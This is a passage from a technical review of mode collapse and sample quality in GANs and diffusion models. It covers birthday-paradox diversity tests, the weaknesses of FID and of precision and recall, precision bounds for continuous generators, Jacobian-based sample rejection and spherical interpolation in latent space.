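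Theory had suggested that mode collapse could happen. With a discriminator of size n, the training objective can come within ε of its best value even if the generator produces only on the order of $n \log n/\varepsilon^2$ images. Goodfellow and colleagues' theory predicted a perfect copy of the data distribution, but a finite discriminator can detect only some differences between the generated and real distributions. Arora and Zhang then trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes and found that the diversity of the generated images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off.

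*PacGAN* repeated the test on CelebA with batches of 1,024 images, using a majority vote of three reviewers to identify repeats. For DCGAN, the estimated chance of a repeat in a batch was 1, 0.42, 0.86 and 0.65, from the smallest discriminator to the largest. These estimates do not support a steady relation with discriminator size. Having the discriminator judge images in pairs lowered the estimate to at most 0.33, and to zero at the two middle sizes.

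The estimate of N is unreliable when some images are much more common than others. If image i has probability $p_i$, the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2$$

and squaring gives common images most of the weight. Suppose that one image has 1% of the probability and the rest is spread over billions of images. The chance of drawing the common image at least twice is

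$$1 - 0.99^s - s(0.01)(0.99)^{s-1}$$

which passes one half at s = 168. An investigator who assumed equal probabilities would conclude that the generator had about 20,000 images. Borji also notes that the birthday theorem assumes uniform sampling. Arora and Zhang answer that such a concentration would itself be a failure of training. This is a fair defence of the test as an alarm, at least if the training data contain no equally common image, but it does not rescue the estimate of N.

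Passing the test does not rule out mode dropping. A face generator that never produced a man could still produce millions of different women. Poor image quality can also interfere with the test. In DCGAN's bedroom images, the closest matches shared a pattern of corruption, which Arora and Zhang counted in 43 of 900 samples. The generator was repeating a defect, while the clean images had no convincing duplicates. They also tried variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, but the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

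### FID, precision and recall

Most evaluations replace human judges with a trained network. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, an investigator passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 features for each image. The investigator then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set, with subscript r for real and g for generated:

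$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The formula gives the squared distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. Blurred images and missing modes can both raise it, so a high FID could mean either problem. FID is also insensitive to rare modes. If a generator drops a mode with share p of the data and is otherwise perfect, the first term is only p² times the squared distance between that mode's mean and the mean of the rest of the data. For a mode with 1% of the data, that factor is 0.0001.

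FID can miss large errors too, because it uses only means and covariances. For example, the real values of a single feature might form two tight clusters, at −1 and 1. A generator that produced one Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would have a FID of practically zero, even though many of its values would fall in the empty space between the clusters.

Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the real images' variety they cover. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour (usually k = 3). Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn in the same way around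 the generated images.

| Measure | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Large losses of realism or variety | Rare missing modes, and errors that leave means and covariances unchanged |
| Precision | Unrealistic images | Missing modes, and endless repeats of one realistic image |
| Recall | Missing modes | Modes that are present but much too rare, and unrealistic images |

Recall can fail to detect that a generator produces a mode far too rarely, because isolated generated images have large balls. A handful of generated images in a neglected mode may cover most of the real images there, and a few outliers may cover real images that the generator cannot produce. Coverage avoids this by using balls around the real images instead and counting how many contain at least one generated image. This helps to explain how Lin and colleagues' small GAN could score well on recall and badly on coverage.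 A continuous generator cannot avoid producing some poor samples between well-separated modes, so low precision is not always a fault of training.

All these measures depend on the network that supplies the features. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics and Their Unfair Treatment of Diffusion Models*, collected human judgments of realism and compared them with existing metrics. No metric correlated strongly with the judgments. People found images from the best diffusion models more realistic than their FID scores suggested, and differences in diversity did not explain the gap. They attributed the gap partly to the metrics' reliance on Inception-v3, and recommended features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. A small difference in FID between a GAN and a diffusion model is therefore poor evidence of which produces more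 realistic images.

Some faults lie in the metrics' formulas, so better features would not fix them. In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics Are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested metrics for realism and variety on simple cases where they knew how a metric should respond to a particular failure. None of the metrics met all the requirements. A metric that falls short on some of them may still respond correctly to the failure at issue. An investigator can check this by removing a mode from a set of real images and seeing whether the score falls. This check does not guard against someone inflating the score by searching for images that score well.

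### Repeated faces

Counting classes or objects in generated scenes cannot detect a generator that produces one particular face too often. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, looked for such faces using only generated samples, without the training data or the generator's weights. They used a face-recognition network to turn each image into a vector, and measured the distance between two faces by the angle between their vectors.

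Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 faces as anchors and another million for comparison. For each anchor, they counted how many of the million lay within a fixed distance, and called the anchor with the most neighbours the worst-case dense mode. They also scored any face I′ by its average similarity to n random samples:

$$\mathrm{MCCS}(I') = \frac{1}{1-\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(I',G(z_i))\right)}$$

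The similarity s falls from 1 for identical features to 0 at a chosen cut-off distance. A higher score means a denser neighbourhood of samples, but the score is not the probability of generating the same face again.

For StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, the densest face scored 0.62 and a random face scored 0.35. The 80 nearest neighbours of the densest face were almost identical to it, while those of the random face varied. In a separate check on StyleGAN2, trained on the same photographs, anchor sets of different sizes led to roughly the same person, so that model's densest face was not due to chance in one sample. In a larger set of ten million StyleGAN faces, the 24 densest looked alike, which suggests that they lie in a single crowded region.

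The repeated face may still be rare, since eighty near-copies in a million images is one in 12,500. If the face is no more common than that, it would take about 21,000 samples to have even odds of seeing it twice, and the birthday test with 400 images would miss it. Repeats in the training data probably don't explain the result. The most photographed celebrity in CelebA-HQ appears 28 times in 30,000 images, but StyleGAN's densest face scored nearly as high when the training set was FFHQ, in which nobody appears twice (0.64, against 0.67 for CelebA-HQ in the same comparison). Any population of faces has a densest one, so running the search on real photographs would show how much crowding to expect from the data alone.

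To test whether other measures would detect a repeated face, Wu and colleagues built a set of 18,000 different faces and a second version with 1,000 added copies of each of three faces. They trained a StyleGAN on each. FID hardly changed, from 15.36 to 15.93, while the neighbour score of the densest face rose from 0.59 to 0.81, so the neighbour score clearly detects heavy repetition. But the copies were in the training data, so a generator that reproduced them was matching its data, which is not mode collapse as defined here. Whether FID failed depends on the real images used for comparison, because it should have stayed low if they included the same copies.

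Wu and colleagues also looked for a cause of the crowding. It persisted when they balanced the training set by race and gender, repeated the training ten times, changed the resolution and trained for longer. They concluded that none of these factors caused it, though some affected its severity. Longer training lowered the average score from 0.51 to 0.43, and StyleGAN's densest faces scored about 0.64, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for its predecessor.

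The researchers then reduced the repetition without changing the generator. They grouped random codes into clusters, counted how many images from each cluster resembled the densest face, and drew fewer new codes from the clusters with high counts. For a StyleGAN with 128-pixel output, the score of the densest face fell from 0.66 to 0.61, while FID rose only from 5.93 to 5.95. Each code still produced the same image, so only the frequencies of the images changed. Reweighting codes can make rare images more common, but it cannot add a face that no code produces.

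Another repair was to take the codes of the 100 faces most similar to the densest one and reject some of the new codes that fell inside their convex hull (the smallest convex region that contains them). This lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.64 on StyleGAN's predecessor. Taken literally, the procedure should do nothing. The hull of 100 points in a 512-dimensional space has no volume, so a random code has no chance of landing in it. The program presumably used a looser rule, which makes the reweighting of clusters the clearer demonstration.

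### Rare cats, and the difference between sameness and poor quality

A recent comparison shows how easily low quality can be mistaken for mode collapse. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used generated images to help a classifier recognise rare cat breeds. They cut three breeds in a pet dataset to 20 training images each and five others to 50. For each breed, they trained FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model. They then added 500 generated images per breed to the classifier's training set.

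When trained without generated images, the classifier was 12.8 percentage points less accurate on the rare breeds than on the common ones. Adding FastGAN's images widened the gap to 15.4 points, and adding Stable Diffusion's narrowed it to 11.1. Only the harm from FastGAN was statistically significant, based on three training runs. Gupta and Brown attribute this harm to mode collapse. Their main evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the classifier's features, in which FastGAN's images of the rarest breeds formed two or three tight clusters away from the real images.

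Gupta and Brown also report a "coverage" distance, which is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one. On the three rarest breeds, it averaged 14.68 for FastGAN and 8.93 for Stable Diffusion. Despite its name, this measures realism rather than variety. A generator that returned one training photograph 500 times would score a perfect zero, while one that produced 500 very different but blurry cats would score badly. Measuring from each real image to the nearest generated one would come closer to coverage, though that distance would also be large if the generated images were varied but unrealistic.

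The other evidence does not separate poor image quality from lack of variety either. FastGAN's average FID was 234.0, against 95.9 for Stable Diffusion, and its sample images had blurring and colour artefacts. Poor quality alone could account for the larger distances and some of the harm to the classifier. Simple transformations of the real photographs, such as flips and rotations, had an FID of 94.0, so much of Stable Diffusion's score probably reflects the small number of real images available for comparison. Those transformations also widened the average accuracy gap to 14.8 points, although no generator was involved. The tight clusters suggest a lack of variety, but the plotting method, t-SNE, distorts distances, so the size of a cluster is an unreliable guide to the spread of the images.

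The comparison between GANs and diffusion models is also unequal, because Stable Diffusion had learned from a very large collection of images before training on the 20 cats, whereas FastGAN had no prior training. To isolate mode collapse, an experimenter could give both models the same prior training, select generated images that judges find equally realistic, and compare the distances among each model's images with the distances among photos of real cats of the same breed.

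## Why a continuous generator produces poor samples between modes

Even the best possible training would leave some poor samples. A generator is a continuous function, so its output never jumps as the latent code changes. If the training data form separate clusters, the generator must either leave clusters out or place some samples in the gaps between them. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018) describe this dilemma in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*.

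### From a connected prior to connected output

Suppose the real data form two clusters, A and B, separated by a distance D, and a generator G produces images in both. A straight line in latent space joins a code whose image lies in A to one whose image lies in B. A Gaussian prior has positive density everywhere, so every code on the line is a legitimate input. Along the line, the distance from the generated image to A goes from zero to at least D. Because G is continuous, this distance changes without jumps, so at some point it equals D/2. The image there lies outside A, and it lies outside B because every image in B is at least D away from A.

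The generator maps some codes to images in the gap between clusters, and because it is continuous, it also maps a small ball of codes around each of them into the gap. A single code has zero probability under a Gaussian, but every ball has positive probability, so random samples will sometimes land between the clusters.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that if a generator is continuous and its prior has connected support, the support of the generated distribution (roughly, the places where samples can fall) is always connected. This covers StyleGAN, whose latent inputs lie on a hypersphere, which is also connected. The result applies within each BigGAN class but not across classes, because the class label is a separate, discrete input and no path of permitted inputs leads from one class to another.

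A generator can avoid the gap between clusters by producing only one of them. Khayatkhoei and colleagues proposed this as a cause of mode dropping, since a generator may give up a cluster to avoid the bad samples it would produce in reaching it. They trained GANs on points from several separate line segments, and in each of five runs a single generator covered the segments with one connected shape that ran through the gaps. To fix this, they trained ten generators together and rewarded each for producing samples distinguishable from the others'. This still failed when all ten were used equally often, because some generators had to share a segment and left parts of it uncovered. The method worked once the model learned how often to use each generator and stopped using the surplus ones.

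### A one-dimensional example

Let the data consist of two values, −1 and +1, each occurring half the time, and let the latent code z be one number from a standard Gaussian. Consider the generator

$$G(z) = \max(-1, \min(1, Lz))$$

which is a line of slope L, clipped at −1 and +1. Codes above 1/L give exactly +1 and codes below −1/L give exactly −1. The remaining codes give values that never occur in the data, and their share of the samples is

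$$P(|z| < 1/L) = 2\Phi(1/L) - 1$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. For large L, this is about 0.8/L.

| Slope L | Codes that give values in between | Share of samples in between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 38% |
| 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 8% |
| 100 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.8% |

A steeper generator shrinks the region but no finite slope removes it. Only a jump at zero would do that.

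Mode dropping can reduce the number of bad samples. If the line keeps its slope of 2 but is centred on z = 2 instead of zero, the values between −1 and +1 come from codes between 1.5 and 2.5, which hold only 6% of the probability, down from 38%. However, −1 then makes up 93% of the samples and +1 only 0.6%. A discriminator that penalised unrealistic values more heavily than missing ones would push the generator towards this outcome.

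### The limit on precision

In *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020) used the argument to derive an upper limit on precision, the share of generated samples that fall on the real data. They assume a standard Gaussian prior of any dimension and data split equally between two clusters a distance D apart. The generator must put equal shares of its samples in the two clusters and have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, meaning that moving the code by a distance r never moves the output by more than Lr. This constant corresponds to the slope in the earlier argument.

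If the precision is α, the codes that produce cluster A have α/2 of the prior's probability, and so do the codes that produce cluster B. Outputs in the two clusters are at least D apart, so their codes must be at least D/L apart. If we enlarge each set of codes by a margin ε = D/(2L), the enlarged sets overlap at most along their edges, so their probabilities add to at most 1.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the least probability that such a margin can add. Among all sets with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least when its boundary moves outward by a fixed distance. A half-space with probability α/2 grows to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2) + \varepsilon)$, so

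$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2) + \varepsilon\right) \leq 1 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \alpha \leq 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{2L}\right)$$

Tanielian and colleagues state their theorem in a slightly weaker form that follows from the same inequality:

$$\alpha + \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)\right]^2\right) \leq 1$$

The clipped line reaches the sharper limit exactly. With D = 2 and L = 10, it puts 92% of its samples on the data. No generator with that Lipschitz constant can do better while producing both values equally often, even with a 512-number latent code, because the limit does not depend on the dimension of the latent space.

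### Many modes

The limit tightens as modes are added. For M equally common modes, each at least D from the others, the same reasoning gives

$$\alpha \leq M\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1/M) - \varepsilon\right)$$

provided that the generator covers all of them equally.

| Number of modes | Highest possible precision, ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
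| 1,000 | 17% | 71% | 97% |

The columns correspond to the clipped lines with slopes of 2, 10 and 100. Tanielian and colleagues prove a related bound that also allows for missing modes, assuming that the enlarged regions divide latent space into equal shares. If D and L stay fixed, the bound falls to zero as the number of covered modes grows, although the table shows that it falls slowly for a steep generator. In a two-dimensional experiment, Tanielian and colleagues brought precision close to zero with 25 clusters spaced 27 units apart.

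The arrangement of the regions in latent space also matters. For two modes, the best boundary is a flat cut through the centre. For three, it consists of three flat pieces that meet at equal angles, like the blades of a propeller. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) used a theorem by Milman and Neeman that extends this pattern to any number of modes up to one more than the latent dimension. The best regions are then cones around equally spaced directions. Issenhuth and colleagues proved that a generator with this layout has nearly the highest possible precision if its Lipschitz constant is large enough and the modes are equally common and roughly equally far apart.

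Trained GANs partly follow this layout. If flat boundaries separate the classes in latent space, a linear classifier should be able to predict an image's class from its code. Issenhuth and colleagues found that it did so for 90% of codes on MNIST, 65% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and 27% to 31% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When they varied the generator's width, precision correlated with this classifier's accuracy at 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Those correlations come from only five widths, and a larger network could improve both without one causing the other.

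### Rejecting samples with a large Jacobian

In the clipped line, the derivative is L in the gap and zero everywhere else, so discarding every sample with a nonzero derivative would remove all the bad values. Tanielian and colleagues applied the same idea to images. They measured the generator's sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the code:

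$$\|J_G(z)\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial G(z)_i}{\partial z_j}\right)^2$$

Calculating the norm of the generator's Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass for each output value, which is too slow for images. The method therefore estimates it by adding small random changes to each code, usually ten, and averaging the squared change in the output relative to the size of the noise. It then ranks the samples and discards those with the largest norms, which requires no retraining.

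On a mixture of nine Gaussian clusters in the plane, keeping the 70% of samples with the smallest norms gave almost perfect precision. The gains on images were smaller. Keeping 80% of the samples had these effects on a GAN with a gradient penalty:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2% to 93.3% | 93.7% to 91.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 86.3% to 89.8% | 88.2% to 84.9% |

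As expected from the theory, the rejected images included digits that looked like both a 0 and a 6, and shoes with impossible shapes. But recall fell on both datasets, so the method also removed useful images. FID also worsened, from 24.3 to 33.1 on MNIST. Tanielian and colleagues claim higher precision than the multi-generator model of Khayatkhoei and colleagues on both datasets, but on MNIST that model had slightly higher precision (93.4% against 93.3%) and a much better FID (16.8).

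They also applied the method to a pretrained BigGAN, one class at a time. Unrealistic images were concentrated among those with the largest norms. For bubbles and house finches, whose images vary a lot, rejection gave a better trade-off between precision and recall than ordinary truncation. Truncation worked particularly well for parachutes, which Tanielian and colleagues regard as a simpler class with a single mode. This difference fits the theory, since a class with one mode has no samples between modes to reject.

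Jacobian rejection gave weaker results in a later test, in which Issenhuth and colleagues applied it to TransGAN, a GAN built from transformers, to compare it with their own method. Precision rose from 72.8% to 73.3% on CIFAR-10, from 64.2% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 75.7% to 78.1% on STL-10, another set of small photographs. Their own method, which trains the generator on a latent space with the boundary regions cut out, also made modest gains, with precision of 74.9%, 65.6% and 77.8% on the same datasets. Most of the images scored as unrealistic evidently do not come from a thin, steep region that an investigator can cut away.

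### Whether photographs form separate clusters

The connectedness argument is a theorem, but its relevance to photographs depends on whether real images form separate clusters. Brown and colleagues tested this indirectly. Using Wasserstein autoencoders, which also turn random codes into images through a continuous network, they compared one model trained on a whole dataset with a set of models trained on one class each, with the same amount of computation. If the classes are disconnected, the separate models should do better.

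| Dataset | FID, one model | FID, one model per class | FID, one model per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Splitting by class improved results on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, while splitting at random made them worse, so the extra networks alone do not explain the gain. On SVHN, random groups did at least as well as real classes. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made results worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class. Clustering the CIFAR-100 images automatically gave a better FID of 134.3. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, a 2026 paper, still cites this work as evidence that different image classes lie on disconnected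 sets. But separate models would also do better if the classes were merely very different, with a few real images between them.

Issenhuth and colleagues offer another, weaker test. They used k-means to cluster images by features from a pretrained network, and found that a linear classifier could recover the clusters with 93% to 98% accuracy. But k-means always divides its space with flat boundaries, so a linear classifier could recover the clusters even if the images formed one continuous cloud.

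In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) call it an open problem whether natural images form separate modes. They suggest that GANs may do well on CelebA because its images of faces don't form separate modes. We can easily imagine a series of realistic portraits that gradually turns one face into another, but it is much harder to imagine realistic photographs between a frog and a lorry.

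A strict gap is not necessary for the difficulty to arise. Salmona and colleagues considered data from two equally common Gaussian clusters whose tails overlap, so that the support is connected. If each cluster has standard deviation σ and their centres are a distance d apart, a generator that matches the data exactly needs a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$\sigma\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

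To match clusters centred at −10 and 10 with σ = 1 exactly, a generator would need a Lipschitz constant of about 5 × 10²¹, which no trained network will reach. An approximate match is much easier. With a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, a generator could put as little as 0.4% of its samples between −5 and 5, and few users would notice them.

### Whether the limit on steepness matters

Every trained network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the theorem is only informative if that constant is small relative to the distance between modes. Salmona and colleagues measured the constant for GANs trained on pairs of one-dimensional Gaussians. The share of samples between the clusters was close to the minimum that the network's Lipschitz constant allowed, so the limit mattered in this case. When they applied spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer can stretch its input, the generator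 had a Lipschitz constant below 1 and produced only one of the two clusters. They then used a penalty to aim for constants of 5, 15 and 25. As the constant rose, the generator began to produce both clusters, but training also became more prone to mode collapse, so there may be a trade-off between a steep generator and stable training.

The evidence from images is less direct. Issenhuth and colleagues trained a class-conditional GAN with only five latent numbers and used its output as a synthetic version of CIFAR-10. They then trained ordinary GANs, without labels, on these images. A generator with enough latent numbers could in principle match a dataset that varies in so few ways, but its precision levelled off at about the same value as on the real CIFAR-10. They concluded that separate classes limit precision more than image complexity does. However, a GAN that Salmona and colleagues trained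 on real handwritten 3s and 7s produced few images between the two digits. It did better than on a version of the task with artificially separated clusters, probably because the real digits are less clearly separated.

The theorem also uses the steepest slope anywhere in latent space, called the Lipschitz constant. If a generator is very steep in one small region and gentle elsewhere, the theorem's upper limit on precision could be close to 100% even when the actual precision is poor. Calculating how much of a generator's imprecision is unavoidable requires both its Lipschitz constant and the distances between modes. Those distances depend on how the difference between images is measured, and the Lipschitz constant has to use the same measure. For most large image generators, nobody has reported both numbers.

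### When a large Jacobian does not mean a bad image

A generator may also be steep because the data are varied. If the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the generator G(z) = 100Φ(z) reproduces them perfectly, and its derivative peaks at about 40 at z = 0. Jacobian rejection would therefore discard samples from the middle of the range first, even though every sample is realistic. In images, shifting a striped shirt slightly changes many pixels by a large amount, while the same shift of a plain shirt changes few. A good image of a striped shirt can therefore have a larger pixel-space Jacobian than a bad image of a plain one.

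Jacobian rejection, which is designed to remove samples between modes, can also keep bad samples. If a generator mapped a large region of latent space to the same grey blur, the Jacobian there would be zero and the method would keep every sample from that region.

Other researchers have used the Jacobian for different purposes. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) examined how unevenly the Jacobian stretches different directions in latent space. This unevenness corresponded closely to FID and to the Inception Score, an older measure of image quality, and a penalty that limited it improved both scores on average. *JIVE* (2026) aims to make a set of outputs more diverse by using the Jacobian to find changes during sampling that will alter the final image. High sensitivity is useful for that purpose, so the size of the Jacobian alone doesn't show whether a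 region of latent space is faulty. Finding out requires looking at the images or measuring their realism.

### Judging training by the gap

If a trained generator produces unrealistic images in a region between two modes, the best possible generator with the same Lipschitz constant would have such a region too, so the region does not by itself show that training failed. A generator without one might be worse, because it might have dropped a mode. If a path through the latent space leads from good images of one class through poor ones to good images of another, the generator can produce both classes.

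The amount of probability in the gap is more informative, as is how it changes during training. For the clipped line with L = 10, at least 8% of samples must fall in the gap, so a generator with that slope that put 20% there would be doing worse than it had to. When Tanielian and colleagues trained a GAN on nine clusters, precision rose as the generator moved samples out of the gaps, then levelled off at about 80%. If precision is still rising, further training may help. Once it has levelled off, a steeper network, several generators or a latent space with gaps may be needed. If poor images appear in the middle of a single mode, the connectedness argument does not explain them.

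### Abrupt boundaries in diffusion models

The argument also applies to diffusion models with a deterministic sampler. The sampler builds an image over many steps, but each step applies a continuous network, so the image is still a continuous function of the initial noise and the set of possible outputs is connected. Repeating the steps does allow the function to be steeper. If each of 50 steps stretches differences by a factor of 1.2, the whole process stretches them by a factor of about 9,100. In the clipped-line example, that slope would leave only 0.009% of samples in the gap.

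The experiments by Salmona and colleagues fit this explanation. Their diffusion model put fewer samples between two clusters than the GAN did, even though its network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant. However, on mixtures made from two digit images, the diffusion model did not reproduce the correct proportions of the two modes.

According to *Geometric Decoupling* (2026), earlier work used the Jacobian to study the geometry of GANs and other single-pass models. Researchers have since turned to diffusion models. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025), Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues mapped three flat slices through the latent space of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each slice was the plane through three random latents. They generated 60,000 images from points on each plane, keeping the prompt fixed and the sampler deterministic. They then compared the images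 using CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, and estimated how fast the output changed at each point.

The slices contained regions where images changed gradually, with abrupt boundaries between them. Lobashev and colleagues call these regions phases, by analogy with phases of matter such as ice and water. At one boundary, steps of 0.00001 across the slice switched the image back and forth between a mountain and a lion. Lobashev and colleagues describe this boundary as fractal, because magnifying it showed similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales, down to the precision of the computer's 16-bit numbers. If the model stored its latents as 16-bit numbers, rounding could account for some of the switching in the finest patterns, since neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.001 apart. When Lobashev and colleagues added a little random noise during sampling, the boundaries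 in the CLIP-based map became smooth.

They connect the boundaries to the finding of Brown and colleagues that images lie on separate sets, and support this with a simple calculation. For data in two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation σ, the rate at which the sampler pulls nearby points apart at the midpoint is

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1-\sigma^2}{\sigma^4}\right)$$

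where β sets the speed of the process. When σ is small, halving it makes λ about 16 times larger. Lobashev and colleagues infer that the model's Lipschitz constant diverges at the boundaries. For a real sampler with finitely many steps, this can only mean that the constant becomes very large.

Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, explain when during sampling such a switch happens. At low noise, each denoising step moves the sample roughly towards the nearest real data. A projection caustic is the set of points that have more than one nearest neighbour in the data. If the data are −1 and +1, the caustic is the single point 0. At a noise level σ, the weight that an ideal denoiser gives to +1 is

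$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2x/\sigma^2)}$$

A sample at x = 0.02 has a weight of 51% on +1 when σ = 1, and 98% when σ = 0.1. As σ falls during sampling, the weight changes continuously from nearly even to nearly certain.

To find these moments in real models, Sakamoto and Sakamoto measure how quickly the direction of the denoising step changes when they shift the sample slightly. Like Tanielian and colleagues, they use the norm of a Jacobian, but to time interventions rather than to discard samples. On a diffusion model of CIFAR-10, they tried to steer samples towards aeroplanes. Steering at all 250 steps succeeded every time. Steering at about 10 steps in the sensitive period succeeded 96% of the time, while steering at 11 steps in an earlier period succeeded 4% of the time, no more often than without steering. They used 25 samples per condition and tested only one alternative period, so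 any late period might have worked. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the measure also tended to identify the moments when a disturbance had the largest effect, but for one of six prompts, a mountain and a lion, the relation with perceptual change was reversed.

The connectedness argument applies to diffusion models as well as GANs, and so does the link between separate modes and high sensitivity. The link between high sensitivity and poor images applies less well. In a GAN with moderate slopes, the steep region is wide enough to produce visible blends, such as a digit between 0 and 6. At the boundary that Lobashev and colleagues magnified, a tiny step changed the image from a mountain to a lion, so rejecting sensitive codes there could discard two acceptable images. One-step generators distilled from diffusion models are closer to GANs in this respect, because they must produce in a single pass all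 the steepness that the original model built up over many steps.

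## Sampling the centre, the tails and the unused regions of latent space

The prior sometimes produces the codes that give poor samples between modes, so these samples belong to the generated distribution. But an investigator can also feed a generator codes that it almost never received in training. In a high-dimensional latent space, these include the centre of the Gaussian and most of the straight line between two random codes. Investigators can easily mistake a bad image from such a code for a fault in what the generator learned.

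### Why random codes are never near the centre

The square of each coordinate in a standard Gaussian code averages 1, so the squared length of a code with d coordinates averages d, and its length is usually close to √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.7 whether the code has 100 coordinates or 512. With 100 coordinates, 99.8% of codes have lengths between 7.9 and 12.2.

Although the Gaussian density is highest at zero, codes rarely fall there because there is so little room near the centre. The chance that a code has length r is proportional to

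$$r^{\,d-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

where the exponential is the falling density and $r^{d-1}$ is the amount of space at distance r. In 100 dimensions, doubling r multiplies that space by $2^{99}$. The product peaks at √(d − 1), far from the centre.

This affects straight-line interpolation between two codes. The midpoint of two independent codes has a length close to √(d/2), because each of its coordinates is the average of two Gaussian numbers and has a variance of one half.

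| Numbers in the code | Typical length | Typical length of a midpoint | Chance that a random code is as short as the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2 in 5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 512 | 22.6 | 16.0 | less than 1 in $10^{22}$ |

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, pointed out that in 100 dimensions the midpoint of a straight line between two codes is over four standard deviations shorter than an ordinary code. In 512 dimensions, the midpoint is about nine standard deviations shorter, and a point a tenth of the way along the line is three standard deviations shorter.

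During training, the discriminator almost never scored an image from a code like the midpoint, so nothing pushed the generator to make those images realistic. A poor image there shows how the network extrapolates and is not evidence of a fault in the generated distribution.

### Spherical interpolation

White's remedy was to follow an arc instead of a straight line. He borrowed a formula that Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations:

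$$\mathrm{slerp}(z_1, z_2; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2$$

Here θ is the angle between the two codes, and t runs from 0 to 1. Two random codes in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so at the midpoint each code has a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which restores the length to about √d. When θ is 90 degrees, the squares of the two weights add up to 1 everywhere on the arc. A sum of two independent Gaussian codes with such weights has exactly the prior's distribution, so each point on the arc, taken alone, is as typical as a random sample.

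White joined the same pairs of DCGAN codes by straight lines and by arcs. The straight lines passed through weak images near the middle and the arcs did not, though he showed only examples and did not measure the difference. The result is a little surprising because this DCGAN had a uniform prior. If a code has 100 coordinates, each between −1 and 1, about nine of them fall outside that range at the middle of the arc. The straight midpoint stays within the range but is too short. In these examples, the wrong length apparently harmed the images more than a few coordinates that the prior could never produce.

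Comparing the two routes also helps explain poor images. A blend caused by a gap between modes will appear on the arc too. If the poor images disappear on the arc, the length of the codes was the likely cause.

In StyleGAN's input space Z, it makes almost no difference whether interpolation is linear or spherical. The midpoints of the two routes differ only in length, and StyleGAN normalises the length of its input vectors, so both midpoints give the same image. The two routes pass through the same series of images at slightly different speeds.

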